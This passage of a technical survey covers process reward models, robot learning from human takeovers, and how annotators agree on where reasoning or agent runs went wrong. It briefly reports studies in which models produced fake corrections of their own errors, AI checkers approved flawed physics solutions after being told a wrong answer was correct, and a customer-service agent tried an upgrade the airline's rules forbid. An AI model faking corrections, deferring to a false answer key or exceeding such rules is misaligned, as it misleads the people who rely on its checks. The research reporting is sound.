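That 87.9 was still the highest score in the comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues), published in November 2026. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.8, the highest among the process reward models. But the comparison includes no leading proprietary model from 2025 or 2026, so it is weak evidence about the limits of current systems. As a baseline, guessing from position alone finds about a fifth of the errors in faulty solutions, according to a calculation in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection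 and Attribution* (2026).

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) includes newer models in a different test. On 100 artificial logic arguments of 7 to 10 steps, GPT-4o found the first error 16% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 82.5%. Gemini classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly, and Chi and Wang take the gap between its two scores as a sign that finding the first error involves more than ordinary step checking. Compounding errors could explain the gap just as well, since a checker with an independent 94.1% chance of judging each step correctly gets four steps in a row right only 78% of the time.

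### Reasoning that corrects itself

The solutions in PRM800K mostly go straight from the question to an answer. Since 2024, many models have instead produced long reasoning in which they try an idea, notice a problem and try another. Suppose step 5 of the train solution had been "Let me check that: 4 × 60 is 240, so the train goes 240 km." The first-error label would still be step 4. The correction, which a trainer would surely want to encourage, would get no label, and some training methods would treat it as wrong because it comes after the first error.

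*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how existing process reward models handle self-correction. All the test solutions reached the right answer, but some contained a mistake that the model later corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the solutions without mistakes and 88% of the self-corrected ones. Math-Shepherd accepted 79% and 27%. These drops are not entirely failures, because a reward model that follows the first-error convention is supposed to report an error in a self-corrected solution.

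They addressed this by also labelling the steps after the first error. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. The corrected train solution would be labelled right, right, right, wrong, right. The rules also remove the ambiguity about later steps by stipulating that a valid deduction from a false value is wrong. A language model applied the rules to produce 1.7 million training examples.

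The score for the whole solution has to change too. Under the product rule, one step with a probability of 0.2 caps the score at 0.2, however good the later steps are. Yang and colleagues used the score at the final step instead. When their reward model chose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, 81.6% of its choices were correct, against 77.8% for the next best. It also scored highest at judging individual steps, but it had an advantage because that test used the same labelling rules as its training data.

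Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built recovery into the mathematics. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

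If $\beta_t$ is always zero, this becomes the old product, with $q_t = 1-\alpha_t$. The first-error convention is the special case in which nothing can ever be repaired. In the train example, $p_4$ is 0.17. If the correction at step 5 has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.8, then

$$p_5 = 0.17 \times 0.9 + 0.83 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

The product would have given 0.15. The repair term improved accuracy modestly. When Gan and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% in a search that used the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue, and from 74.4% to 73.6% when the scores were used to choose among finished solutions. The benefit may be modest because the training data contain so little about repair. The human step labels came from PRM800K, where labelling stops before any repair can happen, so the model had to learn about recovery mainly from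 whether final answers were correct. Public datasets also contained too few examples to check the model's repair estimates, so the team used a language model to label about 10,000 new pairs of steps.

Other researchers keep the first-error label but let the checker read on before placing it, because an exploratory step can look like a mistake until later steps use it. In the *GPRM* experiments, a checker that saw only the steps so far put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases. Showing it the rest of the solution cut this to 15.7%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that marks can also come too late. A faulty step may look plausible when it appears and clash only with what follows, so the first step that a checker rejects when reading forward may be a symptom of an earlier error. They therefore test whether each step can support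 the next one, and then search for the origin of any clash. Reading ahead is easy when the solution is complete but awkward during a search, because the system has to finish each candidate before it can judge the current step.

All these methods depend on recognising a genuine correction. In tests described in *FoE* (2026), researchers inserted a hint that the reasoning contained an error. Some models corrected the error, some refused, and some made a fake correction. In the alternative solutions that models wrote after their first one, refusals and fake corrections outnumbered real ones. *First Try Matters* (2025) attributes the gains from training on reflective text to better first attempts, not to better error correction. If useful corrections are less common than the frequent "wait, let me check" suggests, stopping at the first error loses less information than it seems to. Automatic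 labels have the opposite weakness, because they can credit a bad step that a later one corrected, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes.

### Can people check reasoning they could not produce?

Process supervision assumes that annotators can tell a right step from a wrong one, which is doubtful for hard mathematics. The experts who labelled ProcessBench had doctoral-level training, had passed an exam and only had to find errors, not solve the problems. They still hesitated whenever they were unsure how a correct solution would go, and Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed on where the error was.

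The team acknowledges that the discarded cases probably include many of the hardest ones. A high ProcessBench score therefore shows that a system can find errors that experts agree on when given a reference answer, but not that it can find errors those experts would miss.

The usual reply is that checking is easier than solving, and that annotators can have help. PRM800K's labellers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the OpenAI team did not want to bias them towards one method. Such help works well for training on old exam questions but is unavailable for unsolved problems, where reliable checking would be most valuable.

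Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model without annotators. They took the solutions from PRM800K without the labels, inserted a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. They then trained the reward model to choose positions for the first error that made the signs probable across several solutions at once. On ProcessBench, the reward model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model scoring each solution separately, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

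The team attributes the gain to judging several solutions together. There is still a ceiling, now set by the language model's own judgement. Before the team added a correction, the scoring method sometimes gave high scores to consistent but false labellings that put the error at the same step in every solution. The reward model's choices among sampled solutions were correct up to 6.9 percentage points more often than the most common answer, and the model also worked as a reward in reinforcement learning. But those tests measured final answers. The evidence that it finds the right step is still its agreement with the ProcessBench experts, so it is unclear how well it locates errors that experts would miss.

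A more direct response is to create errors whose location is certain. Chi and Wang start from a logical argument that a theorem-proving program has verified, corrupt one step, and use the program to confirm that that step's new conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. They then recompute the later steps from the false conclusion to keep the rest of the argument coherent. This method does not require an annotator to understand the argument. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use of formal verification tools to produce accurate step labels.

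These labels do not depend on human ability, but they cover only reasoning that someone can translate into a formal language, and Chi and Wang generate errors from a fixed set of templates. Transfer to ordinary mathematics has been weak so far. Training on 20,000 of their examples raised a small Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2. The reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels had reached 56.5, though it started from a stronger mathematical base model.

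## What does a human takeover reveal about when a robot went wrong?

A supervisor can mark a robot's mistakes by taking the controls, without labelling anything. In the dropped-cup episode, the supervisor takes over at step 15, seven steps after the grip slipped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two ways to learn from a takeover. A trainer can teach the robot to copy the supervisor's corrective actions, or can treat the takeover as a sign that the robot's earlier behaviour was poor. The second use depends on when the robot went wrong, but the takeover shows when the supervisor lost confidence, which may be a different moment.

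### Why robots need corrections

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a person. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. The main weakness of behavioural cloning is that small errors compound. A robot that drifts slightly off course reaches situations that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to err again.

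Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, then gets every later step wrong. It will average about 2 wrong steps in a 20-step episode and 7.2 in a 40-step episode, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If it recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the partly trained policy act, asking an expert what they would have done in the situations it reaches, and retraining the policy with those answers added to the dataset. In theory, the total error then grows in proportion to the length of the episode rather than to its square.

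In DAgger's original form, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether to execute the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this suits human experts badly. Drivers whose steering only sometimes has an effect perceive a lag and change how they drive, which makes their actions worse examples. In human-gated DAgger, the driver decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. Only the driver's actions during takeovers join the dataset:

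$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}} = \{(o_t, a^H_t) : \text{the human is in control at step } t\}$$

Here $o_t$ is the policy's observation and $a^H_t$ is the human's action. In simulated driving around parked cars, this method led to faster and steadier learning than DAgger or behavioural cloning.

Corrections alone can greatly improve a robot's success rate. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) used human-gated DAgger on eight robot tasks. With 100 corrected episodes per task, average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, while 100 additional full demonstrations raised it only to 58.3%. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on to a frozen policy using only the operator's actions during takeovers. Two hours of human data raised success at inserting a plug from 10.0% to 53.3%.

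Copying a correction can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns emergency braking, when it should learn to avoid the situation. To teach avoidance, the trainer needs to work out what the car did wrong before the driver reacted.

### Discounting the steps before a takeover

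Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, labels the states in a window around each takeover as "bad". *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the window starts shortly before the takeover, to allow for reaction time, and ends shortly before the supervisor hands back control, because a rescue also passes through undesirable states.

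The algorithm in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) copies the supervisor's corrections and the robot's acceptable actions, and it changes the estimated values of interrupted actions so that the policy avoids them. Researchers have to tune the setting that determines which of the robot's actions count as leading to a takeover.

In the cup episode, a window of 5 steps before the takeover covers only steps 10 to 14, so the policy would copy the slip at step 8 as acceptable behaviour. A window of 11 steps includes the slip, but also four steps of competent carrying.

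Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a gentler version called Sirius. They sorted training samples into demonstrations, takeovers, pre-takeover robot actions and other robot actions. Each class $c$ gets a weight equal to its desired share of the training data divided by its actual share, and the policy minimises a weighted cloning loss:

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[w(c)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

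where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action $a$ in state $s$. Takeovers get half of the total, demonstrations keep their actual share, pre-takeover actions get nothing, and other robot actions get the rest. If the four classes make up 10%, 10%, 10% and 70% of the data in the order demonstrations, takeovers, pre-takeover and other, their weights are 1, 5, 0 and 0.57.

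The policy does not learn to copy an action with a weight of zero, but it is not penalised for taking that action either. If the window is too long, the trainer only loses some good examples. In two simulated tasks, performance fell when Liu and colleagues treated pre-takeover actions like any other robot actions, which suggests that the window removes harmful examples. They set the window to 15 actions because their operator took about 2 seconds to react. Each experiment had only one operator, so another person might need a different window.

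### Making the takeover a penalty

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, drops the window and uses the takeover as the reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the cup episode, the penalty falls on step 14, when the robot was only holding on badly. This need not be a worse mistake than choosing the wrong window, because reinforcement learning can carry the penalty back to earlier actions. The algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action, including penalties that arrive later. If a takeover nearly always follows a slip, the algorithm learns low values for the situations after a slip and for the action that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 14 still counts as 0.94 at step 8. The steps in between also get low values, but if no action there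 could prevent the takeover, the policy has no better action to switch to.

RLIF therefore requires takeovers to be more likely after bad actions than after good ones, and enough varied episodes for the algorithm to find the difference. The last step before a takeover need not be the one at fault. Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing simulated supervisors who responded to poor actions with others who took over at random. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, a robot hand learning to rotate a pen averaged 77.8 with the responsive supervisors and 35.1 with the random ones. Human-gated DAgger averaged 54.0. On a hopping task, the gap was much smaller, 108.5 against 90.9, so the policy must have learned a lot from something other than the timing of takeovers.

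The responsive supervisors were programs that judged each action without the delay of human reaction time. In trials with a human operator, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold cloth with 95% success. These trials show that RLIF can tolerate ordinary human timing on short tasks, but they don't show how much a longer delay would reduce performance.

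*RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty for humanoid robots. The last autonomous action before a takeover gets a reward of −10, and the episode ends with +10 for success or −10 for failure. The takeover does not end the episode, so the algorithm can still take account of what happens afterwards. *RAPID* also discards the policy's outputs between the request for control and the start of the human's correction, because the robot never executes them.

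Without discounting, a successful episode with one takeover gets a total reward of $10 - 10 = 0$. With two takeovers it gets −10, the same as an unassisted failure, so a cautious supervisor can make a successful episode look like a failed one. Setting the size of the penalty therefore means judging how much the robot's independence is worth.

RAPID raised average success on four real tasks from 20.51% to 89.72%, with about an hour of training per task. In the early stages, a small policy learned from a larger one, which raised success from 37% to 59% for picking up fruit and from 15% to 25% for hanging a cup. The final stage, which adds human corrections and the takeover penalty, brought most of the gain, raising success to 89% and 80%. Song and colleagues also ran that stage, with the same number of episodes, on a version that copied all the recorded actions. It succeeded in 18 of 27 fruit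 trials, compared with 24 for the full method, and in 13 of 20 cup trials, compared with 16. The copying version lacked all value learning, including the rewards for success and failure, so the comparison doesn't show how much the takeover penalty contributed.

### Carrying a correction forward

A supervisor who sees a crash coming may take over before the robot has done anything irreversible. The most useful information then concerns the steps that would have followed. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) extend each takeover into this imagined future. Their system predicts the states $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_L$ that the robot would reach if it kept repeating its rejected action $a_n$. It then assumes that the human's action $a_h$ would be better in each of them:

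$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}_i) - \beta \ln \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s}_i)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi(a_h \mid s)\right]$$

The first term makes the human's action more likely than the robot's in the predicted states, with $\beta$ setting how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The second trains the robot to copy the human's action in the state $s$ where the takeover happened.

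It is hard to choose $L$, the number of steps ahead to apply the human's correction. If a car is drifting towards a wall, steering left may be correct now and for the next few steps, but useless once the car is about to hit the wall. A small $L$ leaves out dangerous states, while a large $L$ applies the correction where the human would have done something else. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that accounts for both errors.

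Their interface also shows the supervisor the robot's predicted path, which encourages earlier takeovers. This suits a method that evaluates the robot's upcoming steps, but it is a problem for one that treats the preceding steps as mistakes, because those steps may have been good.

### Taking over too early or too late

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how the timing of a takeover affects the corrections. If the expert takes over early, their effort goes into things the policy can already do. A late takeover can miss the behaviour the policy needs to learn, and the expert may first have to undo the robot's mistake. The researchers compared fixed takeover times in a simulated drawer task, training on the same number of expert actions each time. The success rate was 42% with an immediate takeover and 78% with a takeover at step 80.

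Their system lets the robot request help when an anomaly score exceeds a threshold, then adjusts the threshold according to what the expert does next. If the expert reverses the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold falls. If there is no reversal and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, it probably came too early, so the threshold rises. The update is

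$$\gamma_{i+1} = \gamma_i e^{-\beta y_i}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the threshold at takeover $i$, $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $y_i$ is 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 if neither is clear.

TimelyDAgger gave the highest success after training in 13 of 15 simulated settings. However, a program replaced the human expert, and the human-gated comparison used a rule that triggered takeovers when the robot failed. The results show that timing matters, but the rule may poorly imitate a human who can anticipate trouble.

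The two cues could also help show whether the steps before a takeover were at fault. A reversal is evidence that something had already gone wrong, whereas agreement between the policy and the expert suggests that the preceding steps were fine. A fixed window or penalty treats both kinds of takeover alike. TimelyDAgger uses the cues only to time later requests. I think a natural next step would be to use them to decide which takeovers should lead to a penalty.

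### What does it mean when nobody takes over?

A supervisor who does nothing may approve of the robot's behaviour, but may also be distracted, trust the robot too much or be waiting to see whether it recovers. Taking over also requires effort, so a busy supervisor has good reason to let small errors pass. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures this burden as the number of switches between human and robot control times the delay per switch, plus the number of actions the human performs. Each takeover involves two switches, one to the human and one back. If each switch takes as long as 10 actions, ten takeovers of 2 actions each take as long as 220 actions, while two takeovers of 10 actions each take as long as 60.

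*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a supervisor by the probability that they intervene, given the robot's state and action. This lets us calculate how strong a takeover, or its absence, is as evidence about whether the robot made an error. The following example uses three invented supervisors and a robot that makes an error in 10% of short stretches of behaviour.

| Supervisor | Takes over after an error | Takes over without an error | Chance of an error, given a takeover | Chance of an error, given no takeover |
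|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| Cautious | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Trusting | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8.2% |

If the cautious supervisor doesn't take over, that is strong evidence that the robot did well, but most of their takeovers follow no error. The trusting supervisor usually takes over because of an error, but when they don't take over, the chance of an error stays close to the original 10%. A training method that copies unchallenged actions therefore works best with cautious supervisors, and one that penalises the steps before a takeover works best with supervisors who rarely raise false alarms.

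Real supervisors differ in how long they control a robot. In a study by Ai and colleagues, three operators with varying experience corrected a robot that was hanging mugs. The operators controlled it for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time after the first round. The higher share could reflect slower corrections as well as greater caution.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether copying unchallenged actions helps. After four rounds on two simulated tasks, policies trained only on demonstrations and corrections succeeded 90.0% and 92.8% of the time. Copying everything, including the steps before takeovers, gave 88.0% and 10.8%. Their version of Sirius's weighting gave 71.6% and 78.8%, but its score on the second task had dropped to 37.6% one round earlier, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The 10.8% result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that treating everything a robot does as approved can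 be risky.

There are less literal ways to use silence. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model how takeovers come about, so that both their presence and their absence inform the policy. Peng and colleagues train a value function towards $+B$ for the human's action and $-B$ for the action it replaced, where $B$ is a positive constant. An unchallenged action gets no label of its own. Its value is the discounted value of the best action available in the next state:

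$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

With this method, two mobile robots learned simple navigation tasks within 15 minutes. But when a human takes over, the human's action has the highest value, $+B$. Training therefore pulls the value of the robot's previous action towards $\gamma B$, which is also positive, even if that action caused the trouble. Unlike RLIF, this method penalises only the actions that the human replaced.

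In some systems, such as TimelyDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot decides when to ask for help, so people don't have to watch it constantly. An episode without a takeover then shows only that the robot never asked for help. It isn't evidence that a person approved of the robot's actions, because nobody had to be watching.

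## How accurately do people locate the critical moment?

People often disagree about where a finished record went wrong, even though they can take as long as they like to read it. A supervisor deciding whether to take over from a robot has only seconds. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among readers of solutions that language models had written to hard physics problems. In a pilot, six annotators independently read 18 solutions with numbered steps and looked for the first error, using worked examples and a training video as guidance. The researchers counted how often pairs of annotators gave the same answer.

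| Judgement | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error | 43.4% |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one | 64.3% |

The annotators found it much easier to agree that a solution contained an error than to agree where it was.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. Suppose each annotator finds the true first error with probability $a$, and annotators who are wrong rarely mark the same step. Two annotators then match about $a^2$ of the time, so 43.4% agreement implies that a trained annotator picks the right step about two times in three ($a \approx 0.66$). The true figure would be lower if annotators tended to make the same mistakes, and the estimate is uncertain because the data cover solutions to only six problems.

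In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of 237 new solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 after a structured debate. The two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions that both covered. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps chosen at random. The physicists, the models and the final reference labels all chose the same step in only 19 solutions, which suggests that the 51.4% comes from a sample of about 37. The study also provides little evidence of how well people agree with each other, because nearly every solution had only one human reader.

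### Correcting for lucky agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label, can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. People who nearly always choose the same label will nearly always agree, whatever they are reading. The pilot annotators also rated how coherent each solution was, but Yeadon and colleagues dropped that question after 92.2% of the ratings had the same value.

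Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators check 100 steps and each marks 10 as wrong, but only 5 of those steps are the same. They agree on 90 steps, but chance alone would give $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. For the physics figures of 51.4% and 15.1%, the same formula gives 0.43.

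The F1 score between two annotators also avoids the problem, because it ignores the cases that both consider fine. It is the share of their error labels that the other annotator also gave, which is 0.5 in the example. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people judged whether runs by AI agents contained particular types of error. They agreed on 85.0% of a screened set of these decisions, but their F1 score in the main comparison was 0.548.

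For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately inserted errors into medical reasoning and had physicians check it. On 5,763 steps, pairs of physicians gave the same right-or-wrong label 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69, which implies chance agreement of about 51%. This is respectable agreement, but it was measured on each step separately, so it isn't comparable with the 43.4% for finding the first error.

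Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some labels are missing, and starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. In the dropped-cup episode, marks on steps 8 and 10 could simply count as different, exactly as marks on steps 8 and 19 would. If the researcher uses squared distance instead, the first pair counts as 4 and the second as 121. An alpha for step numbers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researcher used.

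### From sorting words to debugging code

People can locate mistakes almost perfectly when the mistakes are clear-cut. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues asked people without specialist knowledge to find the first mistake in solutions to simple tasks, such as arithmetic and sorting words alphabetically. In one sorting solution, for example, the fourth step drops the word "hypochlorite" from the list. At least three people checked each of 1,200 solutions, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across four tasks. The researchers chose these tasks partly because their mistakes would be unambiguous, so the results are close to the best possible case. Still, they suggest that the low agreement on physics was not mainly due to carelessness.

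Failed runs by AI agents are harder to label, because annotators usually have to decide which of several errors caused the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had three experienced developers label 220 such runs. Before any discussion, the developers' agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on which component of the system was responsible and 0.64 on which step. In describing the annotation, the researchers don't specify how they measured the distance between steps. They write that the runs were "evenly distributed" among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one independent label.

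There is no agreement coefficient for the 184 runs in Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built. Three experts divided the runs between them and recorded whether they were certain of each label. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert. The group discussed those cases until everyone agreed, instead of taking a majority vote, and then each expert reviewed some of another's labels. This probably caught many mistakes, but a reviewer who can see the existing label is not giving an independent opinion.

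The highest agreement on agent runs comes from *TRAJDEBUG*, where three people labelled each run. Fleiss' kappa for the decisive step was 0.91 on 400 airline and retail customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which averaged 120 steps. Both values nearly match the raw pairwise agreement, 91.2% and 66.7%, because two people rarely pick the same step by chance in a long run.

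The kappa for the coding runs covers only 86 of the 110 that were labelled. It excludes the hardest cases, the 24 runs in which all three annotators chose different steps. Since no pair agreed on those runs, pairwise agreement across all 110 was about $86 \times 0.667 / 110 = 52\%$. The published figures also imply that all three annotators agreed on 43 runs, or 39% of all 110.

### Why careful people disagree

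An annotator may face many candidates for the critical moment. In one of the customer-service runs, which lasts 49 steps, a customer wants to change a flight reservation and perhaps upgrade it within a budget of $200. The automatic analysis in *TRAJDEBUG* found nine separate errors in that run.

| Step | What happens | Who might mark it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The agent ignores the hours the customer asked for, but still finds a suitable flight | Someone looking for the first error |
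| 25 | It offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, which the airline's rules forbid | Someone looking for the decisive error |
| 27 | It tries to book the upgrade and the payment fails | Someone looking for the first visible symptom |
| 45 | After repeated payment failures, it passes the customer to a human | Someone looking for the point of no return |

The human annotators chose step 25. Their instructions were to find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure and to ignore mistakes the agent later corrected.

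Runs with many errors are normal. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, *TRAJDEBUG* found an average of 7.62 errors per run, counting only steps that all three annotators had independently called wrong. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.538 on whether a step was an error, but only 0.378 on what became of the less important errors (whether the agent repaired them, they persisted or they never mattered). People therefore seem to find it harder to judge an error's consequences than to recognise the error, which helps explain why they disagree about decisive errors.

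Researchers also define the critical step differently. Chen and colleagues look for the step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, they blame the fact-checker's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, so they would probably blame the invention. Even annotators who share a definition must use judgement. Those looking for the point of no return must decide how much recovery to expect, since a capable agent could have withdrawn the forbidden upgrade at any time before step 45.

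In the physics pilot, readers disagreed most about exploratory steps. A solver may try conservation of energy, find that it doesn't help and switch to another method, and readers can disagree about whether the first attempt was a wrong turn or ordinary problem-solving. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count any false claim made during such an attempt as an error, but not the abandoned attempt itself.

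### Where an error enters and where it shows

Some disagreements arise because an error becomes visible long after it enters the run. In the 88 Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the error entered, and at most 126 steps after. A language model located the points of entry, which fell within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. In the 11 runs where the point of entry came after the human label, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

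Written reasoning has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose step 2 of the train solution divides 2.5 hours by 150 km to get the train's "rate", and step 3 multiplies this rate by four hours to get a distance. Step 2 is odd but true, since hours per kilometre is a rate, whereas the distance in step 3 is false. One annotator might mark step 3 because it contains the first false statement, and another might mark step 2 because it calculates the wrong quantity.

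*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, by a different group of Wang and colleagues, describes this gap formally. Let $I_i = 1$ if the problem and the earlier steps support step $i$, and let $O_i = 1$ if step $i$ is a valid basis for the next step. A reader who only checks each step against what came before stops at $\tau_{\text{forward}}$, while one who also looks ahead stops at $\tau_{\text{both}}$:

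$$\tau_{\text{forward}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{both}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \text{ or } O_i = 0\}$$

In the train example, the forward reader stops at step 3 and the other reader stops at step 2. The other reader can never stop later than the forward reader. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the forward checks can always find $\tau_{\text{both}}$, because two solutions can pass and fail the same forward checks but differ in whether a step supports the next one. However, looking ahead doesn't settle where the error began, because when two steps clash, either of them or an earlier step could be at fault.

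Sometimes the record lacks the information an annotator needs to find the error. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers could not reliably identify the cause, because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In other cases, the failure may not have been caused by any agent. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from one hand-built system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human labels still name a responsible agent and step for each of these runs. Some of them might have failed anyway because of an earlier mistake, but the labels don't distinguish those runs from ones that failed because of the crash.

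### Marks that start from a suggestion

Long records are tiring to read, so researchers often let a language model suggest where the error is. This may save time and help annotators notice things they would have missed. It may also anchor them, meaning they stay close to the suggestion instead of forming their own view. If several annotators see the same suggestion, anchoring raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

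The *TRAJDEBUG* annotators saw suggestions from three models, which had access to the task's requirements and the details of the failure. In the customer-service runs, the final human label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's suggestion 76.8% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6's 64.5% and GPT-5.4's 53.2%. In the coding runs, the highest match rate for any model was 55.8%. *TRAJDEBUG* notes that no single model consistently determined the labels. This is somewhat reassuring, but annotators could still have chosen among the three suggestions instead of searching the whole run. The models matched the human labels more often on the runs where people agreed more. Anchoring on the suggestions could explain this, but so could those runs being easier. To separate the two explanations, some annotators would have to label the same runs without suggestions.

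Yeadon and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AI checkers, giving seven language models flawed physics solutions and telling them that each solution's wrong final answer was known to be correct. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact first error when it saw no answer. The models approved the solution in 98 of those cases when told the wrong answer was correct, but in only 2 when shown the true answer. People may be less suggestible, but the result is a reason to be cautious about giving annotators an answer key. Of 99 exam questions that the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically flawed.

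### What the remedies hide

The most direct remedy is to define the moment more narrowly. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators to mark the first false claim even if it had no effect on the answer, so annotators didn't have to judge consequences, which is the less reliable part of the task. Narrow definitions can work very well. For example, annotators placed the robot retry keypoints within an average of 0.19 seconds of each other. But the marks may then point to things that matter little. Among the physics solutions, 24 reached the right answer despite containing an error. In 22 of these, the error was in an abandoned or repaired line of reasoning, concerned a side remark, or was too small to change the answer. The other two had a serious flaw in the main argument.

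Another remedy is to accept any mark that is close enough. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents with a critical step and a tolerance span, the smallest unbroken stretch of the run that contains all the acceptable answers. The span is more informative than a fixed margin because it can be narrow for an obvious mistake and wide for a gradual one. Their best automatic system found the exact step in 44.89% of runs and a step within the span in 58.73%.

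Counting marks one step apart as agreement also makes agreement by chance more likely. In a ten-step solution, two people who mark steps at random match exactly 10% of the time but come within one step of each other 28% of the time. If the solutions in the physics pilot were about that long, correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.37 for the annotators' 43.4% exact agreement and 0.50 for their 64.3% agreement within one step. Agreement still rises after the correction, so some of their disagreements were probably genuine near misses. AI checkers in the main study showed no improvement beyond chance. Allowing them an error of one step raised their average score by 11.1 percentage points, but random placement would have gained 13.6.

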